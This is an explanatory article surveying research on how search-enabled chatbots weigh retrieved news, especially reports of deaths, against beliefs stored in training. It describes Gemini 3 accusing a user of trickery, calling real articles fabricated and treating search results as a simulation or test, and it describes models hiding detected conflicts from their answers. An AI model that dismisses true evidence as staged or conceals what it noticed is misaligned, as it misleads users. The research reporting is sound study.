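A model that searches must first write a query. OpenAI says ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, and one of its examples adds the year 2025 to a query about cancer drugs. Adding a year is risky if the model writes as if its training text had only just ended, because the wrong year brings up old pages. A search for "Dick Cheney 2024", for example, could return a page of articles written while he was still alive. The extracted Opus 4.7 prompt warns against this and tells Claude to use today's actual date.

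Some products don't search the live web. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for organizations with strict data rules, in which ChatGPT uses pages that OpenAI has indexed and stored. A death this morning can't appear there until OpenAI updates its copies. A search can also fail. Anthropic's documentation for its search tool lists error codes for problems including too many requests, an overlong query and an internal fault.

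### The Stanford audit

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how well chatbots answer questions about the day's news with search turned on. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, French for Africa, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The language model Gemini 3 Flash used these to write 25 multiple-choice questions a day per service, each about a detail such as a number, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions, usually within a day of publication, for a total of 12,600 answers. Over four of the days, the researchers also gave four of the chatbots 100 questions to which they had added a false detail.

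| Chatbot | Correct, all six services | Correct, Hindi | Correct, questions with a false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested |

Chatbots that search are quite good at reporting same-day news, although multiple-choice tests overstate their accuracy. In a test on one day in April, they answered 87% of questions correctly when given answer options, but only about 70% of the same questions without them.

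Much of this accuracy depends on the search tool. When Suzgun and colleagues switched it off for the US and Canada questions, the accuracy of the models they compared fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, where guessing would give 20%. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. The models themselves were the same, so a chatbot that answers news questions very well one day can do poorly the next if its product doesn't run the search.

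The audit provides much less evidence about whether a chatbot will search at all. Each question included the date, required a detail that only recent reporting could supply, and came with an instruction to cite any sources used. A passing question about where a politician lives has none of these cues.

### Errors of retrieval and errors of reading

The chatbots made 1,497 errors. Three language models sorted them into categories by majority vote, and all three agreed on 54.5% of them. In 38.8% of the errors, the search had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the same topic with different details, and the chatbot answered from that page. Together these retrieval problems caused 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the right source caused only 3.3%.

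Suzgun and colleagues use the term "inference override" for errors in which a model replaces the evidence it found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. This is the category closest to disbelieving the news, and it accounted for 123 errors, or 8.2% of all errors and about 1% of the 12,600 answers. Retrieval problems made about 8.5% of all answers wrong, which supports the view that a wrong answer about recent news usually starts before the model has read the right report.

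The 1% is probably too low for deaths. The audit often asked about things on which a model has no firm stored belief, such as how many detainees were moved from Syria to Iraq, so the report had nothing to contradict. A report that a famous person has died contradicts a great deal of training text. The researchers also acknowledge that retrieval and reasoning are less separate than the percentages suggest, because the model itself writes the queries and chooses among the results.

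### English sources for Hindi news

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, against 89% to 91% for the other services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so the researchers checked the retrieved sources. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) recounts one question that asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a model found 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%.

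Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education news, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may also have pushed English pages up the search results. Even so, the finding suggests a particular risk for people known mainly outside the English-speaking world. A Hindi newspaper may report an actor's death hours before anyone edits the English article about him. A chatbot that retrieved only the English page in those hours would cite it correctly and still say that he was alive.

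Search results also depend on which publishers a model can access. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues think this reflects the BBC's restrictions on AI crawlers, and how far each company respects them, at least as much as search quality. GPT-5 and Claude still answered most questions correctly using other sites. When a death is reported, though, a model may see only pages that repeat the news, which give it less reason for confidence than the report that confirmed it.

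### Questions that assume something false

The questions with a false detail test for the opposite mistake, accepting something untrue. In one, the user correctly said that nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe had been found dead, then asked who the six survivors were. The BBC article had described only the nine victims. One answer option repeated that description word for word, so a model that matched the text without checking whom it described would have mistaken the victims for the survivors.

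GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was best at spotting false details, did so 20% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the models often take the user's version of events as given and then look for information that fits it. Models sometimes flagged a false detail and still answered incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false details but got only 46% of the questions right, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and got 70% right, because its search often found the correct facts anyway.

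ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture looks like the reverse of this behaviour, but one product can do both. A stored belief can outweigh a true premise in the user's question if the model doesn't search, and a false premise can shape the query and the reading of the results if it does. The researchers chose small false details for the audit that would be hard to notice, so GPT-5 would presumably accept a false report of a famous person's death less than 64% of the time. Still, a rule that makes the model search more often will reduce false denials without necessarily making it better at rejecting hoaxes. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, for example, retrieved pages before it told users that Trump had died of rabies.

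## How models weigh a retrieved report against a stored belief

A model with a report in its input can follow the report, keep its stored belief or give some other answer. Researchers have measured this with much the same experiment since at least 2021. They ask a model a question without any documents and record the answer. Then they ask again with a document that contradicts that answer, and classify the new answer as stored (the same as before), contextual (taken from the document) or other.

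### Early results and why they disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created contradictions by swapping names. They took questions whose answer was a person, place, organization, date or number, and had software replace every mention of that answer in the relevant passage with another one. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and calculated a *memorization ratio*:

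memorization ratio = stored answers / (stored answers + contextual answers)

The ratio counts only the stored answer and the document's answer, so a model that gives each 20% of the time and nonsense the other 60% has a ratio of 50%.

The researchers trained models from the T5 family to answer questions from a retrieved passage. A model trained on general questions rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A model trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Larger models kept the original answer more often. On questions close to the training data, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. If that trend had continued, today's much larger models would hardly ever follow a document that contradicted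 what they had learned.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swapped names were the problem, because they leave a passage that makes no sense. In one such passage, London is the capital of the United States and has the Washington Monument. The researchers had ChatGPT write new passages instead. They first asked a model a question and had it write out the background to its answer. They then replaced the answer with another of the same type, such as Jeff Dean for Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and had ChatGPT make up a fluent passage to support it. A separate program checked that the passage supported the new answer. The researchers dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since its stored belief was evidently weak. Finally, the model chose between its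 stored answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 mostly kept their stored answers when the contradicting passage had swapped names, but mostly gave them up when it was fluent. When ChatGPT was given two fluent contradicting passages and none supporting its stored answer, its memorization ratio was only 3.7%, so it followed the passages about 96% of the time. Across the eight models in the study, the ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%.

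*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts this 96% with 47%, its figure for how often the models in the 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues kept their stored answers. The size of the gap means little, because the 2021 study tested a different kind of model and reports a range of results that depends heavily on the training data, not a single figure. The explanation is still well supported, because Xie and colleagues got both results from the same models by changing only how they made the passages.

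Obituaries are normally fluent, whether true or false. These results therefore suggest that a model will usually accept a single obituary, but not that it will accept true ones more often than false ones.

### Confidence and plausibility

An experiment that only plants false documents would give a perfect score to a model that ignores documents. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) avoided this in *ClashEval* by including cases in which the document is right and the model is wrong. They wrote 1,294 questions in six subject areas, including drug doses, Olympic records and news. They then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts, changing a name like Bob Green to Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface, and multiplying some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10.

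The models followed a document less often when its answer was further from the truth. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted the document's answer when the document gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Wu and colleagues also found that models were less likely to follow a document when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10 percentage points of extra confidence, the likelihood fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. They measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer before seeing a document.

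Both effects go in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but the effect of confidence looks too weak. Suppose a document is 10 times as likely to make its claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who was 50% sure the claim was false should then give it a 91% probability of being true, and someone who was 95% sure should give it only 34%. The steepest slope in *ClashEval* implies a fall of about 20 points over the same range, not 57. The comparison is rough because the probability of an answer's words isn't the same as the probability that the answer is true.

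Wu and colleagues also compared one document with five, adding four on similar topics. The table uses their results for two models.

| Model | Documents | Follows a correct document when its own answer is wrong | Follows a wrong document when its own answer is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 90.3% | 58.2% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 86.8% | 38.3% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus | 1 | 90.1% | 28.7% | 3.1 |
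| Claude Opus | 5 | 77.8% | 23.7% | 3.3 |

The last column divides the first percentage by the second, which gives an approximate likelihood ratio. GPT-4o is only about 1.6 times as likely to repeat a single document's claim when the document is right as when it is wrong, so its agreement adds little evidence beyond the document itself. With five documents, GPT-4o was better at telling right from wrong, mainly because it followed wrong documents less. Claude Opus hardly improved, and it more often gave answers that matched neither its stored belief nor the documents.

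When given one correct document, the six models in the study kept their own wrong answer in only 4% to 7% of cases. They gave up a right answer for a wrong document more often, in 31% to 63% of cases. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the gap is large enough that ChatGPT's repeated denials of Cheney's death look unusual for a model that has read a report of it.

The news questions are the closest to a report of a death, because they are about articles that the Associated Press published in March 2024, after the models' training. GPT-4o answered 9% of them correctly without the article and 97% with it. But the answers were numbers, such as the points a player scored in a basketball game, and the models had few firm beliefs about these for the article to contradict.

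### How the task changes the result

A model may follow a document too readily for one purpose and too little for another. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested this by giving models the same conflicts in five tasks. The model had to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from its stored knowledge with the passage as a distraction, give both the passage's answer and its own, or answer from two passages that contradicted each other.

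To identify a stored belief, the researchers asked each question in several wordings and kept it only if the model always took the same side. The plausible contradictions came from existing collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer. The passages supported an answer that the model didn't favour, so they weren't necessarily false. For the implausible contradictions, GPT-4o rewrote passages into nonsense, such as the claim that a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

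When instructed to answer from stored knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still often departed from its stored answer if a passage plausibly contradicted it. The model gave its stored answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its stored belief. All six models made both mistakes to some degree. Only the copying task was largely unaffected, presumably because copying a sentence doesn't require judging whether it is true.

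These results also matter for how an app presents a news story to a model. If the app asks for a summary of an obituary, the model will probably report the death even if its stored belief is that the person is alive. If the user asks where the person lives and the obituary is one of several search results, the model itself has to determine how much weight to give the obituary.

Sun and colleagues also tried making the contradicting passages more persuasive. Adding an explanation of why the stored belief was wrong made models rely on the passage more, but repeating the passage worked about as well or better. Most models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* discounted such repeats, so the effect of repetition may depend on whether the copies appear as separate messages or as one long passage.

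Stored beliefs can also distort the measurements, because many studies use a language model to grade the answers. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of people on 50 answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the human graders' agreement with each other was 0.90, and GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.79. GPT-4o sometimes rejected answers that were correct according to the passage because they contradicted what it had learned in training. A grader whose training ended before somebody's death could mark the correct answer wrong for the same reason.

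### The three-regime framework

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of these conflicts seem to disagree because they mix up three situations, or *regimes*, and that a different factor matters most in each:

- In *single-source updating*, the model sees a document without having stated an answer of its own. The quality of the document's writing matters most.
- In *competitive integration*, the stored answer and the document are both in play, for instance because the model has already answered. What matters most is how firmly training established the stored answer.
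- In *task-appropriate selection*, an instruction tells the model which source to use, and the instruction matters most.

Jeripity Venkata tested the framework on five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and music. The questions fell into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, used as a measure of how often the fact appeared in the training data. The contradicting document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. For competitive integration, the model first answered the question and then received the false sentence with a note that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer.

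| Model | Sentence alone, well-known subjects | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

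Most of the models accepted a bare false sentence almost every time, even about famous subjects. After giving their own answer first, all of them except Gemini became clearly more resistant, especially on well-known subjects. This resistance depended on the answer being the model's own turn in the conversation. When the user only wrote that the model had said something before, GPT-5.5 still accepted the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

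The instruction had by far the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five did so essentially every time. The last column comes from a smaller test of 100 questions, in which the models received the same false sentence with a warning that it might contain errors.

In Abernathy's exchange, ChatGPT had already denied that Cheney was dead when it received the Newsweek article, and Cheney was very well known. The models were least likely to accept a new claim under those conditions, but Claude and GPT-5.5 still did so in about 7 out of 10 cases. It isn't surprising, then, that ChatGPT accepted Cheney's death once it could read an article.

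The framework is useful for sorting earlier studies, but its test supports some parts better than others. Jeripity Venkata never varied the quality of the writing, so the claim that writing quality matters most for a lone document still depends on the older studies. Contrary to the prediction, Llama 4 Maverick resisted lone sentences about well-known subjects, partly because some of the random substitutions were absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king the father of the US senator Rand Paul. DeepSeek's rates after answering were low partly because about a quarter of its replies were evasive and gave neither answer. The paper's discussion also mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed false claims about well-known subjects after answering. In the paper's results, that is the rate for obscure subjects.

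### Model size, familiarity and wording

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on 31 open models to see which of its findings held up. They told each model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. The earlier experiment had suggested that larger models rely more on what they have memorized, and that all models do so more for frequently mentioned countries.

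Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often, as Longpre and colleagues had also found. Across all the models and six kinds of fact, the correlation between model size and how often the model gave that answer was 0.53. Part of the reason is that small models know less. The smaller ones couldn't say who wrote any of the test books even without a contradiction, so they had no stored answer to keep.

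How often a country appears in ordinary text made a clear difference in 17 of the 31 models, but almost none in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts so firmly that more mentions no longer matter. If so, the gap between famous and obscure people could shrink as models improve, though Jeripity Venkata tested recent models and most still showed it.

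The wording of the question had a much bigger effect than either. For Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of..." changed the rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. Further training after the main training raised the rate by an average of 21 points in one version of Mistral's Ministral 3 but lowered it by 13 points in Alibaba's Qwen3.

Irrelevant text could also change the answer. With about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same text made some other models give the memorized answer more often. A fluent passage supporting the false claim made all 31 models rely on it more. These wording effects are a reason not to treat the percentages in these studies as fixed properties of a model. The effects may be smaller in chatbots, since many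 of the tested models were base models or quite small.

### Facts that change and facts that don't

In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote lecture about her group's research at the University of Copenhagen, Augenstein (2025) reports that documents changed models' answers less easily for facts that change regularly than for static facts, even though the changing facts are more likely to have changed since training. The group built a dataset called DynamicQA, which contains static facts that have only one answer, temporal facts that change over time, and disputable facts that depend on one's point of view. They then gave models documents with altered answers. A fact's changeability predicted the models' resistance better than its subject's popularity did.

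Jeripity Venkata found no such effect. The number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, used as a measure of how changeable the facts were, did not improve the predictions once page views were taken into account. Both results may be right, because DynamicQA contains facts that do change, while the director of a finished film stays the same however often people edit the database.

Neither result settles what to expect for deaths, because being alive looks like a static fact until the person dies. If models treat "alive" like a static fact, they should accept reports of a death easily, whether true or false. If familiarity matters more, they should accept these reports less easily when the person is famous.

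Augenstein also describes DRUID, a dataset of real claims paired with documents retrieved from the web. These documents contradicted the models' stored beliefs less often than those in artificial datasets, and the models went against a document less often than artificial tests had suggested. They relied more on fact-checks, which tend to be direct and assertive, and on documents published after the claim, but less on long documents. A short news story that announces a death in its first sentence has most of the features that led models to rely on a document.

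### Memory heads and context heads

Some researchers have looked inside models for the parts that favour one source over the other. Each layer of a language model contains several *attention heads*, components that move information from earlier words in the input to the position where the model predicts the next word. According to Sun and colleagues, Jin and colleagues (2024) identified some heads that specialize in the document's answer, called context heads, and others that specialize in the stored answer, called memory heads. Switching off or altering some of these heads can change which answer the model gives.

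Fouilhé and colleagues used the *logit lens* to find the layers at which a model's choice between its memorized answer and the document's answer becomes visible. This technique converts the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. In every model family, the probabilities of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This shows where the preference becomes readable, but not which components caused it.

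Jeripity Venkata notes that the names "memory head" and "context head" describe only what a head mostly does. Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2025) found heads switching roles after slight changes in the degree of conflict. What a head passes on depends on the words in the input, so a head that mostly supports the stored answer when the prompt contains one false sentence can support the document's answer when the prompt contains a longer passage. Li and colleagues also found that the effects of altering several heads don't simply add up, which makes it hard to steer a model by changing individual heads.

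Researchers are also unsure how much knowledge the heads contain. They have often assumed that a model's facts sit mainly in the *feed-forward* parts of its layers, which process each position separately. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the neurons it studied there without changing the models' predictions much, and suggests that the attention weights may hold more knowledge than people had assumed. There is therefore little reason to expect that a single component stores "Cheney is alive" and can be turned off.

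### When the documents disagree with each other

When a search returns an obituary along with older profiles, the obituary conflicts with both the profiles and the model's stored belief. Xie and colleagues tested such mixtures by combining passages that supported the stored answer with passages that contradicted it. The table gives the memorization ratios for two of the models they tested.

| Passages supporting the stored answer | Passages contradicting it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
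|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

A single supporting passage brought GPT-4 back to its stored answer half the time, even when two passages contradicted it. With equal numbers of supporting and contradicting passages, GPT-4 favoured the stored answer, and more strongly for popular subjects. Its ratio reached 80% for the most popular ones. The order of the passages had little effect on GPT-4 but a large effect on some other models. PaLM 2's ratio was 39% when the supporting passage came first and 72% when the contradicting passage came first.

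If current models still behave like this, they could easily disregard one obituary retrieved alongside several old profiles of a famous person, even though the profiles are no evidence against the death.

A stored belief seems to matter very little when enough documents contradict it. *Three Regimes* cites *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) for memorization ratios below 3.6% when models received 50 to 100 passages. A model may therefore accept a death that has been in the news for a week much more readily than one that a single outlet reported an hour ago, even if the reports are equally reliable.

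In the two-passage task from *Task Matters*, the correct response was to acknowledge the contradiction and present both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradicting passage was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd. Presenting both answers makes sense when two experts disagree about the grooves on Phobos, but it would be a mistake with last year's interview and today's obituary, which don't conflict because the person died in between.

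Reports of the same death can also contradict each other. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of Benazir Bhutto, the former prime minister of Pakistan, who was killed after a rally in Rawalpindi in 2007. CNN reported at the time, citing the Interior Ministry, that she died of a gunshot wound to the neck. According to another source, Pakistani officials announced that she had fractured her skull against her vehicle. The researchers asked 32 models which cause the officials had initially announced. A complete answer had to include both accounts, and none of the models gave both.

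Pan and colleagues did not show the models the reports, so the case tests what models recall about a disagreement, not how they weigh two articles they are given. The study contains 1,094 such questions. The best model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of them and just one for nearly all the rest. Models tended to omit the account that appeared in fewer web documents. They gave both accounts more often when more documents supported the less common one, whereas more documents for the dominant account mainly made models more likely to recall something about the subject.

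Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger models on average, but it could also remove a correct qualification from an answer. Without reasoning, the small model Qwen3.5-4B gave Marilyn Monroe's date of death as 5 August 1962 and included a note that some accounts give 4 August. With reasoning switched on, it gave only 5 August, and its answer included the claim that no reputable source had a different date.

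Early reports of a death often differ on the cause or time. If the death occurred shortly before a model's training cutoff, the model may learn only the version that spread most widely. If it later retrieves a corrected report, it may treat the correction as contradicting what it learned in training.

### Whether the model mentions the conflict

A model can follow a document and still warn the user that the document contradicts what it learned in training. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured how often five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, do this. They used questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, along with two existing collections. A language model then wrote documents supporting a wrong but believable answer.

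In most of the collections, the models adopted the wrong answer more than half the time. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most often and drew the fewest warnings. GPT-5.4 gave warnings most often, and both GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their stored answers more often than the other models did.

Luo and colleagues distinguish *silent adoption*, in which the model follows the document without mentioning any conflict, from *flagged adoption*, in which it points out the conflict and follows the document anyway. Silent adoption was more common. Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning traces but left it out of the answer, so a user who couldn't see the trace wouldn't know that the model had detected it.

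For a newly reported death, flagged adoption is often the best response. A model that answers "My training data describes him as alive, but Newsweek reports that he died on Monday" gives the user both the news and a reason to check it. Luo and colleagues count flagged adoption as a failure because all their documents were false. In their test, models that mentioned a conflict were much more likely to keep the stored answer, which was correct. If developers trained models to give retrieved reports less weight because of such results, the models might reject more true reports of deaths along with more planted falsehoods.

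### What carries over to deaths

None of these studies tests reports of deaths separately. Most give the model a false statement and treat its stored answer as correct, but after a real death the stored answer is wrong. A low memorization ratio makes a model look gullible in these tests, though the same tendency would help it accept a true report of a death. *ClashEval* is more useful because it measures how often the same models accept false statements and how often they reject true ones, but its questions are about doses, records and dates, not whether someone is alive.

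Some studies use real changes. *ClashEval* includes recent news, and DynamicQA includes facts that change over time, although the researchers altered the documents. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* replaced some answers with alternatives from SituatedQA, a dataset in which the right answer depends on the time or place. With these more realistic substitutes, the model kept its stored answer less often on questions whose answers it hadn't seen in training. Fouilhé and colleagues open their paper with a real change, Spain's victory over Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final, but test models with false capital cities.

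The closest evidence on real documents comes from Kortukov and colleagues (2024). According to Sun and colleagues, that study found that models correct outdated or mistaken answers more reliably than artificial tests suggest, but are more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appears anywhere in the document, even in an unrelated role. Obituaries contain many details that could match a model's stored answers. For example, if a user asks where a politician lives and the obituary mentions the family home the model already has stored as the answer, the model may repeat it without mentioning that the politician has died.

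A direct test would compare people who died after a model's cutoff with living people of similar age and fame. Researchers would give the model a true report of each death in the first group and an equally fluent false report of death for each person in the second, then repeat the test with older profiles added to the input. A good model would accept more of the true reports than of the false ones, which requires using the source, the date and other details that differ between them.

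No one has yet run such a test, but existing results suggest that a single readable article should usually be enough to make a current model report a death, whether or not the death is real. Old profiles, an earlier denial in the same conversation and the person's fame should all make the model less likely to accept the report. However, the planted documents in these studies rarely describe events that happened after the model's training, whereas a true report of a recent death always does. A model that assumes little time has passed since its training data ended may take the article's date as a sign that the article is fake.

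## Why models call true reports fiction, satire or a test

A model can summarize a report correctly and still keep a stored belief that the report contradicts, by calling the report a forgery, satire, a story set in the future or material for a test. ChatGPT came close to this when it told Abernathy that whatever he had seen was probably satire or misinformation, but it hadn't opened any article at that point. The clearest cases in which a model had the material in its input involve Google's Gemini 3.

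### The Gemini 3 cases

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Gemini 3 a day before Google released it on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model insisted that the year was still 2024, when its training data ended. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google search results. It replied that he was trying to trick it, called the material fabricated and listed supposed signs of AI manipulation.

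Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini looked up the day's headlines, and its replies accepted the date and apologized for doubting him. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes Gemini as writing that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

Gemini had some reason to trust its own search more than Karpathy's screenshots, which anyone could have edited. But the screenshots were still some evidence, and a model that can't search could have replied that it had no way to check.

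The problem is older than Gemini 3. In April 2025 a user of Gemini 2.5 found a note in its reasoning that dates in 2025 were far in the future and probably came from a wrong clock on the user's machine. When asked about this, Gemini apologized and withdrew the explanation, but still wrote that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now", according to the user's forum post, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*.

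Turning on search doesn't always prevent this either. In February 2026 another user published excerpts from the reasoning traces of Gemini 3 Pro, which had searched the web before answering. One question was about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. Kirk, a conservative activist, had died in a shooting in September 2025. In its reasoning, the model called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and described a counterfactual world in which Donald Trump had won the election, JD Vance was vice president and an assassin had killed Kirk. It even took the current date given in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a simulation.

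Gemini then planned to answer as if the results described current reality. The user found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending a lot of time on the hypothetical. In other traces, Gemini treated pages as suspect because they were dated 2026, and counted GPT-5.2, a model already in use, among "fictional" future systems. A third user reported that Gemini 3 treated nonfiction about current events as fiction.

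These traces were summaries of the model's reasoning, so their wording may not be the model's own. The Kirk case still shows that a model can answer correctly after rejecting the evidence in its reasoning. The trace would have led a reader to expect a denial, and nothing in the answer revealed the mismatch.

### How a wrong date makes a test seem likely

A model that has the date wrong can reason correctly and still conclude that a true report is staged. Suppose three established outlets independently report that a 31-year-old man has died. On the assumptions used earlier, the chance that all three would falsely report a living man's death is one in a trillion. But if someone invented all the pages for a test, the pages would be expected to agree.

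Let *t* be the probability, before the model reads anything, that the documents in its input are invented, and suppose that 1 in 100 invented sets would report this man's death. Let *d* be the probability that he has died since the training cutoff. Leaving out the one-in-a-trillion case, the probability that the pages are invented is:

P(invented | three reports) = 0.01t / [0.01t + 0.95³ × d × (1 − t)]

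| Time since the cutoff, as the model assumes | Result if *t* is 1 in 1,000 | Result if *t* is 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 25% | 95% |
| One year | 0.6% | 25% |

If the model is certain that no time has passed, *d* is zero and the result is 100% for any *t* above zero. Reports from more outlets wouldn't lower that figure, because they make an ordinary mistake less likely but don't make a staged set of pages less likely. A model with the wrong date may therefore respond to better evidence with a more elaborate explanation, such as a simulated news cycle instead of one doctored screenshot.

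The numbers for *t* are illustrative, and nobody has shown that models carry out such a calculation. But the calculation separates two possible errors: a model may underestimate how much time has passed, or overestimate how often people give it invented material.

### How often models reject a page they have read

Larger tests suggest, as the Stanford audit did, that models fail to read a report more often than they read it and reject it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and six open-weight configurations on 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, including 43 about people who had died. Every prompt gave the current date. With search, the models were right on 86% to 95% of the plain questions they didn't decline to answer. They gave outdated answers 6.4% of the time when they relied on search snippets alone and 1.3% when they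 opened a page and cited it.

To isolate the effect of reading, Walters and colleagues then asked three models to check 50 false claims that an athlete still played for a former club. When the models had to find the right page among search results, Google's Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of the 50 claims and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b endorsed 11 of 47. When the prompt already included the athlete's Wikipedia page, Gemma endorsed none and gpt-oss-20b endorsed one of 50. The small model Qwen3-8B still endorsed 8 of 49, down from 16.

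The researchers also used the logit lens on prompts that contained both an outdated claim and the correct page. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer. A model can therefore override a report without writing anything about forgeries or tests, so counting such explanations will miss some cases.

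A change of club is less surprising than a death, and the study didn't record how often models called a page fake. Still, its results suggest that behaviour like Gemini's is unusual among the models it tested, even though those models were also given dates after their training cutoffs.

### Distrust of entertainment news

Entertainment outlets are often the first to report a celebrity's death. The website TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 almost an hour before the television networks confirmed it. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) measured whether models distrust such outlets' style of reporting. The test used real articles from GossipCop, a collection of true and false celebrity news. Of these, 1,421 were entertainment gossip and 379 were hard news on subjects like politics and crime. Four models labeled each article real or fake from its text alone.

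DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called 17.5% of the entertainment articles fake, compared with 7.4% of the hard news articles. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely called real articles of either kind fake, with no meaningful difference between the two.

Writing style doesn't seem to explain the gap. Lai had 50 of the entertainment articles rewritten in the style of hard news. DeepSeek labelled 10% of them fake before and after the rewrite, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. In a separate analysis of 85 errors, about a third of the models' explanations treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, and about a quarter treated entertainment journalism as a weak source. Some did both, and another third did neither. A true report that a singer has died at home could trigger either objection.

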